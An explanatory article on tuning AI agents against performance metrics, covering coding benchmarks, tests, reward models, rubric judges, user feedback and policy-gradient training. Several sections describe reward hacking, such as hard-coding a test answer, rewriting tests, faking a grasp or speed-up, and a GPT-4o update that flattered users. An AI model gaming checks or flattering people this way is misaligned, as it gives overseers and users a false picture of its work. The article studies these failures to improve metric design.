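# Tuning AI agents against predefined performance metrics

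## What is tuned, against which metric, and at what stage

Tuning an AI agent means repeatedly changing it so that it scores higher on a metric its developers set in advance. An agent here is an AI system that works on a task over several steps by choosing actions, such as running code or calling an outside tool. Calibrating agent-based simulations in social science, which means fitting simulated populations to real data, is a different subject.

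A metric is a rule that turns the agent's behaviour into a score. Tuning takes thousands of judgements, and judging the actual goal, such as working software, is slow and expensive, so developers use the metric as a proxy. A good proxy rises when the agent gets better at the job. However, the score can also rise when the agent gets no better, or gets worse, and much of the research on tuning concerns how that happens and what developers can do about it.

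### A coding agent and its tests

An agent that fixes bugs, for example, receives a written report of one and a copy of the software project, or repository, that contains it. The agent reads files, runs commands, edits the code and stops when it has finished. A suite of tests, small programs that each check one piece of behaviour, then runs on the edited code.

This format goes back to *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark of 2,294 problems from 12 Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The best model at the time solved 1.96% of them. By February 2026, the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had vetted, was 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

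Each problem comes with two groups of tests that the agent doesn't see. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the fault is repaired. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after a correct repair, so if one fails, the agent has broken something else.

Developers still have to decide how to turn these results into a number. *SWE-Master* (2026) uses the strict rule: 1 if every test passes, 0 otherwise. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, give partial credit. Their score for a repository task is

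*R* = *g* × *F*,

where *F* is the fraction of the requested checks that the attempt satisfies, and *g* is 1 if every pass-to-pass test succeeds and 0 if any fails. An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requirements earns 0.25. One that meets all 12 but breaks a single existing behaviour out of 100 earns nothing.

### Three kinds of parameter

"Parameters" is used broadly here to mean everything about an agent that tuning can change. The first kind is the weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI started with Kimi K2.7 Code, a downloadable model with about a trillion weights. They kept those weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones, called a LoRA adapter, that modifies the model's calculations.

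Hyperparameters are settings chosen from outside the training run. They include the size of the adapter, the number of attempts the agent makes at each task, and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights.

Developers can also tune an agent's prompts and its harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools and memory and runs its actions. This requires no retraining, and *HarnessX* (2026) reviews the recent history of the approach. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe an automated version in which a language model rewrites its own system prompt, or standing instructions, until a failing test passes, while the other tests check that the changes haven't broken anything else. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) divides the field more finely, treating prompts, memory and tools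 as separate targets of optimisation.

An agent's score measures the model and the harness working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains, so a higher score could come from a change to either. When Mehta and colleagues trained an agent, the share of tasks it solved on the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose from 60.1% to 64.8%. They used the same harness before and after training, so a better prompt cannot explain the difference.

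### Once round the loop

The tuning loop starts with a metric and a supply of tasks. Because a badly designed task trains the agent to do the wrong thing, some developers vet tasks before using them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a review of whether the instructions state every requirement that the tests check, whether the tests enforce the requested behaviour, and whether a trivial or half-finished solution could pass. The developers discard tasks that fail validation.

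Next the agent makes attempts, each one a complete run at a task. Technical papers call an attempt a rollout or a trajectory. *Sandman* (2026) describes infrastructure for this kind of training, in which the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. When the agent stops, the training software extracts its edits as a patch, applies the patch to a clean copy of the project in a second sandbox, and runs the tests there. Only the patch is transferred, so other changes the agent made in its own sandbox do not reach the grader.

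Developers then use the scores to change the agent. If they are training weights, an algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the higher-scoring ones more probable. This changes the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses actions. Mehta and colleagues drew 16 tasks at a time, collected eight attempts at each, and used the resulting 128 attempts for two updates. They repeated this 108 times.

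The choice of metric already matters at this step. If the agent has a 10% chance of fully solving a task, all eight attempts will get the same pass-or-fail score about 43% of the time, almost always because all eight fail. The algorithm then has no difference in scores to learn from. Partial credit can still separate a near miss from a complete failure.

Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints. The developers select one, test it, and decide whether to release it. Before release they may also run regression tests, which check whether the agent still handles everything it used to. Anthropic advises keeping the pass rate on these close to 100%. After release, failures that users report can become new tasks for the next round.

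These stages use three sets of tasks. Scores on the training tasks guide changes to the agent. Developers keep validation tasks out of training and use them to choose between versions or settings. They should use test tasks for neither purpose, because those tasks are meant to estimate how well the chosen version will do on new work. Validation scores are less reliable for this. Picking the best of twenty versions favours one that got lucky on the validation tasks, so its score on them will tend to overstate how well it performs.

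Mehta and colleagues trained on 1,700 tasks, checked that none overlapped with their six test benchmarks, and committed in advance to reporting the final checkpoint. They tuned no hyperparameters on the benchmarks. *FC-SWE* (2026) also kept its 4,518 training tasks separate from SWE-bench Verified, with no repositories in common. But it chose its checkpoint by performance on several validation sets, one of which consisted of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, so a score on the full benchmark is not a fully independent test.

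### Goal, metric and reward

For the coding agent, the goal is to fix the fault without breaking anything else. The metric is the rule applied to the test results, and its score becomes the reward when developers use it as the training signal. The metric and the reward can differ. For example, Mehta and colleagues used partial credit as the reward during training but reported the share of tasks the agent solved outright in a single attempt.

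Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the relation in symbols. Let *r*\* be the true value of an output, which nobody observes directly, and *r̃* the proxy reward. The proxy gap is

Δ = *r*\* − *r̃*.

If both run from 0 to 1, a sound repair that fails a badly written test has a positive gap, and a useless edit that passes has a negative one. Anthropic gives an example of a positive gap from a flight-booking test, in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, though its solution was better for the user.

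Wang and colleagues define a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true order of preference between outputs. This definition suits tuning because the algorithm works by comparing outputs. A metric can therefore score every output too low by the same amount without doing harm, but if it ranks a worse output above a better one, it trains the agent toward worse outputs.

### Three ways a score can mislead

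*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about small training runs, mentions one in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Such a curve shows that the reward has stopped tracking the goal, but not why. There are at least three possible causes, and they call for different remedies.

One risk is overfitting, where the agent fits the tasks used for tuning so closely that it does worse on others. A coding agent trained on ten projects might learn which files in those projects usually contain the faults, which would raise its training score but not help it in an eleventh project. Testing on new tasks exposes the problem, but only if the model didn't see them during training. When OpenAI probed three models from different companies in early 2026, each could reproduce either the original human fix or word-for-word details of the problem statement for some tasks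 in SWE-bench Verified, so the models had evidently seen part of the benchmark during training.

The metric may also be wrong even though the agent did nothing odd. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so an agent that fixes the bug but gives its function another name fails. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them. The audit selected problems that o3 struggled with, so that rate may not hold for the other 362.

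Tests can also err in the agent's favour, by checking too little and passing an incomplete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the company's earlier recommendation to use it. Mehta and colleagues measured their gain of 4.7 percentage points on this benchmark. The same faulty tests graded the agent before and after training, so the gain may well be real, but neither the 60.1% score before training nor the 64.8% score after it is a reliable estimate of how many such problems the agent can solve.

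The remaining candidate is gaming, which means scoring well in ways the metric's designers did not intend. Suppose the bug is a function that computes invoice totals wrongly, and the agent discovers that a test expects 42 for a certain invoice. It can add a line that returns 42 for that invoice and leave the arithmetic broken. If it has access to the test file, it can rewrite the test. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) documents both kinds of behavior in current agents. When the score is a training reward, researchers call this reward hacking, though many use that term for gaming any test.

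Testing an agent on fresh tasks can reveal overfitting but may miss gaming, because an agent that has learned to rewrite tests can do so in any project that leaves them open to editing. To detect gaming, someone has to read what the agent did. Even then, gaming can be hard to distinguish from honest error, because an incomplete fix gets the same score whether the agent overlooked a requirement or wrote only as much as the tests would check.

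### Goodhart's law and two early cases

Economists encountered the general problem before AI developers did. In July 1975, Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, contributed a paper on British monetary policy to a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia says this paper contains the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. As Central Banking quotes it, the law says that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes.

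The regularity behind Goodhart's law linked the money supply to national income. In a first-person account reproduced in an unsigned blog post, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart explains that central banks began to set targets for the money supply in the early 1970s. Each chose the measure of money that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked. He calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

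The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which examined the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following the work of Keith Hoskin. The psychologist Donald Campbell had stated a related law in the 1970s: the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt that number, and the more it distorts the process it should monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, contractors in Texarkana who were paid according to pupils' test gains taught the answers to specific test questions.

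Campbell's contractors had a motive, but tuning produces similar results without one because it keeps whatever raises the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) therefore counts overfitting as an instance of the law and shows mathematically that its severity depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an early experiment, now a standard illustration, in which researchers trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They assumed that the game's score would reflect success in the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats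 and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes this result to rewards for intermediate steps, which changed which policy was best.

The second case involved human judges. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a collaboration with DeepMind, describes a method in which a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The system learns to predict those choices and uses its predictions as the reward. In one simulated task, a robot claw was supposed to grasp an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

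## How a performance metric is built and where it misjudges

Developers build most metrics in one of five ways. They write a formula, run software tests, train a model to predict human preferences, have a language model apply a list of criteria, or collect reactions from users. All five misjudge some attempts, but their errors tend to differ.

### False positives and false negatives

A pass-or-fail metric can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a wrong solution that passes, and a false negative is a correct solution that fails. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, explains that during training, false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalise correct behaviour.

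Suppose an agent submits 1,000 bug fixes, of which 500 are correct. The tests reject 5% of the correct fixes and accept 10% of the wrong ones, so 475 correct fixes and 50 wrong ones pass. The measured pass rate is 52.5%, close to the true figure of 50% because the two kinds of error partly cancel. But 50 of the 525 passing fixes, about 9.5%, are wrong, and training would reinforce them along with the correct ones.

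In general, if *p* is the share of fixes that are correct, *α* the rate at which tests accept wrong fixes, and *β* the rate at which they reject correct ones, then

pass rate = *p*(1 − *β*) + (1 − *p*)*α*.

With the same error rates as before, the reliability of a pass depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds:

| Fixes that are correct | Measured pass rate | Share of passes that are wrong |
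|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.5% | 48.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 1.2% |

On tasks that the agent rarely solves, nearly half of the fixes that pass the tests would be wrong. The tests would also understate progress, since each 10-point gain in the share of correct fixes would raise the pass rate by only 8.5 points. This calculation assumes fixed error rates, but training can change them by teaching the agent which wrong fixes pass.

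### Hand-written formulas

A formula combines quantities that a computer can measure directly. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, give an example from a benchmark in which agents carry out a series of engineering requests on one codebase. When the request is to make a software library faster, the reward is

*r* = *c* × *v*,

where *c* is 1 if the library's outputs are still correct and 0 otherwise, and *v* is 1 if the speed-up exceeds that of a reference solution and 0 otherwise. The speed-up is a geometric mean over the functions involved, and a function that has become slower counts as unchanged.

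If an agent makes one function 16 times faster and another half as fast, the second counts as 1 instead of 0.5, and the geometric mean is √16, or 4. The score would be the same if the second function's speed hadn't changed. With the threshold, as with any pass-or-fail score, a near miss also counts the same as a complete failure.

The typical error is to leave out a condition that the designers took for granted, as happened with the CoastRunners score. While looking for weaknesses in their own benchmark, Zeng and colleagues found that code for the cryptography library BoringSSL could store its outputs and return them whenever an input recurred. One function then appeared to run 194 times faster, against 38 times for the reference solution, because it was reusing stored outputs during the timed runs. The benchmark now changes the inputs slightly on every timed call.

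### Software tests

A metric for a coding agent usually takes the edited code as input and returns a pass or a fail. Anthropic describes this kind of grading as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible. But it can reject valid solutions that don't match the expected pattern, and it can miss faults that nobody wrote a test for.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) divides the missed faults into coverage gaps, where the tests never run the code that the fix affects, and semantic blind spots, where the tests run that code but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a function called PolyFit, which must handle missing data. The test uses only inputs in which both variables, x and y, have missing values, and it passed an incorrect patch from an IBM agent.

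Estimates of how often wrong patches pass vary with what the researchers count. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual review of 251 patches written by an agent using GPT-4, of which 12.75% were wrong yet passed. It also cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, where an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong.

The false-positive rate is much higher when the standard is whether a project would accept the patch. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the decisions of maintainers, the developers who decide which proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) enter a project. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-generated contributions. They would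 have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Even so, the result shows that the false-positive rate depends on the goal, because a patch can fix the bug and be unfit to merge.

False negatives are also common. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the problems had tests that enforced particular implementation details, and 18.8% had tests for functions that were not in the task description. One problem in the second group came from a pull request that fixed three faults in a mathematical function, `nthroot_mod`. The task description covers only one of the faults, but the tests check all three. *SWE-ABS* treats passing the tests as a necessary condition for a correct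 patch, but on problems like these a correct patch can fail the tests.

This happens because, as OpenAI points out, developers wrote the tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and did not intend them as a standard for every possible solution.

### Judging the tasks before using them

Faulty tests are less of a problem if developers can find them before training. *The Verification Horizon* describes several that a human review found. The only instruction in one task is "Code to delete a dataset", but its test requires an output message containing a spelling mistake, so an agent that spells the message correctly fails. Another task describes a bug in how a physics package loads its components, but its tests check unrelated physics calculations.

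People can't review hundreds of thousands of tasks this way, so the Qwen Team built an automated judge. The judge is an agent that reads the task description and the tests, explores the code, runs commands, and can consult the original human fix. It then gives separate verdicts on whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them.

The team compared these verdicts with human labels by measuring precision, the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right, and recall, the share of good tasks that it labels good. The version with worked examples and access to the original fix achieved 100% precision and 83.1% recall on clarity, and 75.9% precision and 87.2% recall on whether the tests matched the instructions. About a quarter of the tasks it approved on that second point were misaligned, so it is useful for filtering tasks but can't guarantee that their tests match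 the instructions.

Training on the filtered tasks raised scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro but left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. The team also found that bad tasks were much more common among those its agent never solved. Anthropic similarly advises, from its own experience, that a task is more likely to be broken than too hard if a strong model fails it every time over many attempts.

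### Reward models

Some qualities, such as a helpful tone, have no test. Developers can instead train a reward model to predict which of two outputs people prefer. The model takes an output and returns a number. The standard way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have rewards *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

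P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))</sup>).

If two outputs have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the probability to 73% for the output with the higher reward, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula, by reducing the loss −log P(preferred output beats rejected output) for each comparison. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would leave the probabilities the same, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

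The formula also assumes that the more consistently people prefer one answer, the more important the difference is. If 95 people in 100 prefer a charming answer to a dry one, the fitted gap between the two scores is ln(95/5), or about 2.9. If a dangerous factual error is so hard to spot that only 55 in 100 prefer the accurate answer, the gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The reward model would then give the difference in charm nearly 15 times the weight of the difference in accuracy, although nobody thinks charm matters that much more.

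Reward models inherit the judges' blind spots, as in the robot claw example. They must also score outputs unlike any that people compared, and their predictions for these may be poor. Wang and colleagues regard the exploitation of such errors as a systemic vulnerability of training on human feedback.

A reward can also favour a feature that nobody meant to encourage. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT increasingly used goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. Its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in late 2025. The optional Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

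The company had trained this personality with a dedicated reward signal, which Rogero describes as a reward model. To test whether the signal was responsible, researchers compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. It applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred to outputs produced without those instructions, and describes a feedback loop in which outputs containing the creatures became training examples for later models.

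The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by the time researchers found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex. The instruction, quoted in Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, banned "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" except where clearly relevant. One goblin in one answer is harmless, so a metric that scores one output at a time cannot detect that goblins appear too often.

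### Rubrics and judging models

A rubric splits a judgement into separate criteria, and a language model acting as judge scores each one. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, combine the results into a weighted average:

*s* = (*w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*r*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₖ),

where *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the scores on the *k* criteria and *w*₁ to *w*ₖ are their weights. If finding the faulty code has weight 3 and checking for side effects has weight 1, an agent that does the first perfectly and skips the second scores 0.75.

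The weights are also a source of error. A strong language model usually chose sensible criteria for this study, but it tended to give too much weight to secondary behaviour. When Yao and colleagues kept the criteria and searched for better weights, agreement with the test results rose from 66.4% to 72.9% on 3,410 new pairs of attempts. In their training runs, the rubric and the tests agreed on which of two attempts was better only about 60–65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Part of this disagreement arose because the judge saw unfinished attempts. But agents trained on the rubric scores solved 51.6% of the test problems, slightly more than the 49.7% for agents trained on test results, so disagreement with the tests doesn't prove that the rubric was wrong.

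Rubrics suit web pages because code can run without errors and still produce an ugly or unusable page. The Qwen Team had judging models score pages from eight AI models on 671 tasks, using checklists that averaged about 26 items. The judges saw the source code and screenshots. Their rankings of the eight models came close to the human ranking, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. On 15,698 individual match-ups, however, the reported agreement with people was only 34–41%. Errors on single pages average out in a ranking of whole models, but training uses the individual scores, so it is more affected by those errors.

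The team then used three kinds of judge to provide the training reward. Two were static, meaning they could examine only fixed evidence such as screenshots and source code. The agent learned to write longer and longer styling and scripting code, which raised its scores from the static judges.

The third judge was interactive. A language model planned actions for the page, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. Software carried them out in a real browser and recorded what happened, and a judging model scored frames from the recording together with the source code. Testing the page this way can reveal faults that are easy to miss in the source code, such as a button that does nothing when clicked. With this reward, the length of the agent's code stayed stable, and the agent's final test scores were higher than with either static judge.

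Some human evidence suggests that the interactive judge selects better pages. In a separate experiment, the team generated four candidates per task and trained only on those the judge approved, which raised a score based on human evaluation from 78 to 84. But this experiment used the judge as a filter, which exposes its weaknesses less than using it as a reward that the agent can learn to exploit.

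The judge is also noisy. When it scored the same recordings five times, a model's rating varied by up to 26 points on a scale derived from the Bradley-Terry formula. The gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Max was about 40 points. Large differences are still visible despite this much noise, but it could reverse the order of two similar versions.

More detailed instructions do not always make a judge more accurate. *The Verification Horizon* describes tasks in which an agent builds a whole program from a written specification and a judge grades the result. Some judges read the code without running it, repaired bugs before grading, or made excuses for failed tests. Successive revisions of the judge's prompt increased how often it picked the best program in a small group, as determined by each project's original tests, from 57.9% to 67.4%. A further revision, with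 longer lists of prohibited commands and extra procedures, lowered the rate to 59.6%.

### User feedback

Users know what they wanted, and their reactions come from real work, but those reactions are hard to turn into a score. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between its company's senior engineers and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each reply from the engineers as positive, neutral or negative about the assistant's previous work. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers who got what they wanted usually moved on to the next request, so a metric that counted praise would miss most successes. Training on these labels nevertheless raised the share of tasks solved on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%.

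Metrics based on user feedback typically err because users reward what they notice and like at the time. Partly for this reason, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

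Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift toward flattery. Suppose, for example, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The frank answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but if user ratings make up 30% of the total, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.65.

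The ratings were only one possible cause, because the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the update's release, automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so they were unlikely to reveal a fault those ratings had helped cause. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

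### Scalability, faithfulness and robustness

*The Verification Horizon* proposes three criteria for a good metric. Scalability means developers can produce the scores cheaply enough for training. Faithfulness is how fully the scores reflect the user's intention. Robustness means the scores stay reliable on varied and hostile inputs, including those from an agent that keeps getting better at raising its score.

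The paper argues that most existing methods are only two of three things: cheap, faithful to what users want, and hard to game. Software tests are cheap and fairly hard to game, but they measure only a small part of what users want. Judging models can assess much more of it at low cost, but a stronger agent can learn to get high scores without doing better work. Expert reviewers are faithful and hard to game, but too slow and expensive for training. A reward model has the same weakness as a judging model, since it reduces varied intentions to a fixed approximation that the agent can exploit. Hand-written formulas, which the paper does not discuss, are mostly like tests in that they take little compute and leave a lot out.

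Calling tests "fairly hard to fool" is generous, since the Qwen Team's own agents found illegitimate ways to pass them and the team had to add a monitor of the agents' behaviour. User feedback is the most disputable case. The team considers it the most faithful source and relatively robust, because users judge by whether the work is useful to them. The GPT-4o episode is evidence against this as a general claim, but the two settings differ. An engineer whose program crashes soon finds out that the assistant was wrong, while someone who receives flattering advice about a personal decision may never find out. Feedback is probably a better metric where users quickly discover the assistant's mistakes.

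Developers can also combine metrics. Anthropic says that evaluations of coding agents typically use tests for correctness and a rubric for code quality, and that developers can either add up the scores or require a pass on each. Requiring both makes false positives rarer but false negatives more common. In the example of 1,000 fixes, a second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would cut the wrong fixes that pass from 50 to 5, but raise the correct fixes rejected from 25 to about 49. The second check would catch fewer of the remaining wrong fixes if it tended to overlook the same faults as the first, and none if it overlooked all of them.

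## How training changes a model's weights to raise its reward

In the tuning loop, reinforcement learning uses scores to change the model's weights, making the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. Nobody shows the agent a correct solution, so training relies on the agent's own attempts.

### The policy gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the policy gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. An action, such as a command to run the tests, is a string of tokens, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because the choices are random, eight attempts at the same bug can all go differently.

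The aim is to raise *J*(*θ*), the average reward that an agent with weights *θ* would earn over very many attempts. The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises *J* fastest. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook updated as recently as November 2026, writes it as

∇*J*(*θ*) = E[ Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *A*<sub>*t*</sub> ∇ log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) ].

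Here *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the situation at step *t*, everything the agent has read and written so far, and *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the action it took. The policy gave that action the probability *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>), and ∇ log *π*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the direction to move the weights to make it more probable. The advantage, *A*<sub>*t*</sub>, is how much better the outcome was than expected. A positive advantage moves the weights to make the action more probable, and a negative one moves them to make it less probable. Σ adds up the steps of an attempt, and E is the average over attempts, which developers estimate from the attempts they have collected. They then move the weights a short distance, set by the learning rate, in the resulting direction.

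In this formula, the reward is only a number that scales each push. The algorithm doesn't depend on how the tests work, so developers can use almost any program as a metric. For the same reason, the update contains no information about why an attempt scored well.

The simplest version uses the reward itself as the advantage. The resulting weight updates point in the right direction on average, but they are noisy. Subtracting a baseline, such as the reward the agent usually earns on that task, reduces the noise without changing the average direction. A pass then has a large advantage on a task the agent nearly always fails and almost none on a task it nearly always solves.

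### Limiting the size of each update

Attempts are expensive, so developers often use one batch for several updates. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that produced the attempts. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, handles this by tracking the ratio *ρ* between an action's new probability and its old one. It maximises

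min( *ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) *A* ),

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. Suppose *ε* is 0.2 and an action had a probability of 10%. If its advantage is positive, the incentive to make it more probable disappears once it reaches 12%. If its advantage is negative, the incentive to make it less probable disappears at 8%. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a coding model, sets the upper limit at 0.28 instead, so that probabilities can rise faster than they fall.

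The limit applies to one batch at a time, and the next batch starts from the new probability. Clipping makes training steadier, but it can't prevent a rare exploit from becoming common. An action whose probability grows by 20% with every batch would go from 0.1% to more than 50% in 35 batches.

Some of an agent's attempts take far longer than others. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, explains that waiting for the longest attempts leaves hardware idle. In some of the models' training runs, the agent therefore receives new weights partway through an attempt and finishes it with a different policy from the one it started with. Mellum 2's developers train only on attempts that are at most two training steps out of date.

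### Comparing attempts in a group

PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network, about as large as the policy, that predicts the reward from each point in the text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources because it uses the average score of several attempts at the same task as the baseline. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GRPO is "rapidly becoming the standard for agentic training".

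For each task, the current policy makes *G* attempts, and the metric gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*<sub>*G*</sub>. The advantage of attempt *i* is

*A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Every token the agent wrote in attempt *i* receives this advantage. The algorithm then updates the weights with PPO's clipped formula. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, and training raised its model's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH from 46.8% to 51.7%. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the update rule stays the same for agents, but an attempt alternates between the model's actions and what the environment returns, such as the contents of a file.

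Suppose the agent that has to repair a faulty invoice function makes eight attempts. Two fix the arithmetic, one adds a line that returns 42 for the invoice in the test, and the other five fail. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484.

| Attempts | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest repairs | 1 | (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29 |
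| One exploit | 1 | (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29 |
| Five failures | 0 | (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 = −0.77 |

The exploit gets the same advantage as a genuine repair. Wang and colleagues group behaviours that earn the same score into an equivalence class, and nothing in the score leads the algorithm to favour one member of the class over another.

If the exploit had been the only pass, the mean would have been 0.125 and the exploit's advantage +2.65, about twice as large. Dividing by the standard deviation has this effect because the deviation is small when nearly all attempts fail or nearly all pass. Lambert points out that removing the division has a drawback, since a rare success on a hard problem can be valuable to learn from. But the division amplifies a rare exploit in the same way. Mellum 2's developers left out the division and compared each attempt with the average of the others. In the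 example, every pass would then get +0.71 and every failure −0.43, so the exploit would still get the same advantage as the repairs.

### Which action earned the score

It is hard to tell from a single final score which of an agent's actions mattered. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it gets worse as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that agents' attempts run from 10 to more than 100 turns, and that in one set-up on SWE-bench they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent makes a wrong tool call at turn 3 and the attempt fails, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

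Training handles this through repetition, because an action's effect on the score shows up across many attempts. In the invoice example, if the agent read the bug report in all eight attempts, the pushes on that action roughly cancel, since the eight advantages add up to zero. If it also reproduced the bug before editing in both honest repairs and in three of the failures, the advantages for that good habit total 2 × 1.291 − 3 × 0.775, or about +0.26. The hard-coded 42 appears in only one attempt, which passed, so it gets the full +1.29. The exploit and the repairs have equal advantages as whole attempts, but a trick that always works gets a more consistent signal than a good method that often fails.

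An attempt's length also affects the update. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens of each attempt, so each token in a 500-token exploit counts ten times as much as a token in a 5,000-token repair. Mellum 2's version weights all tokens in the batch equally, so the longer attempt has more influence overall.

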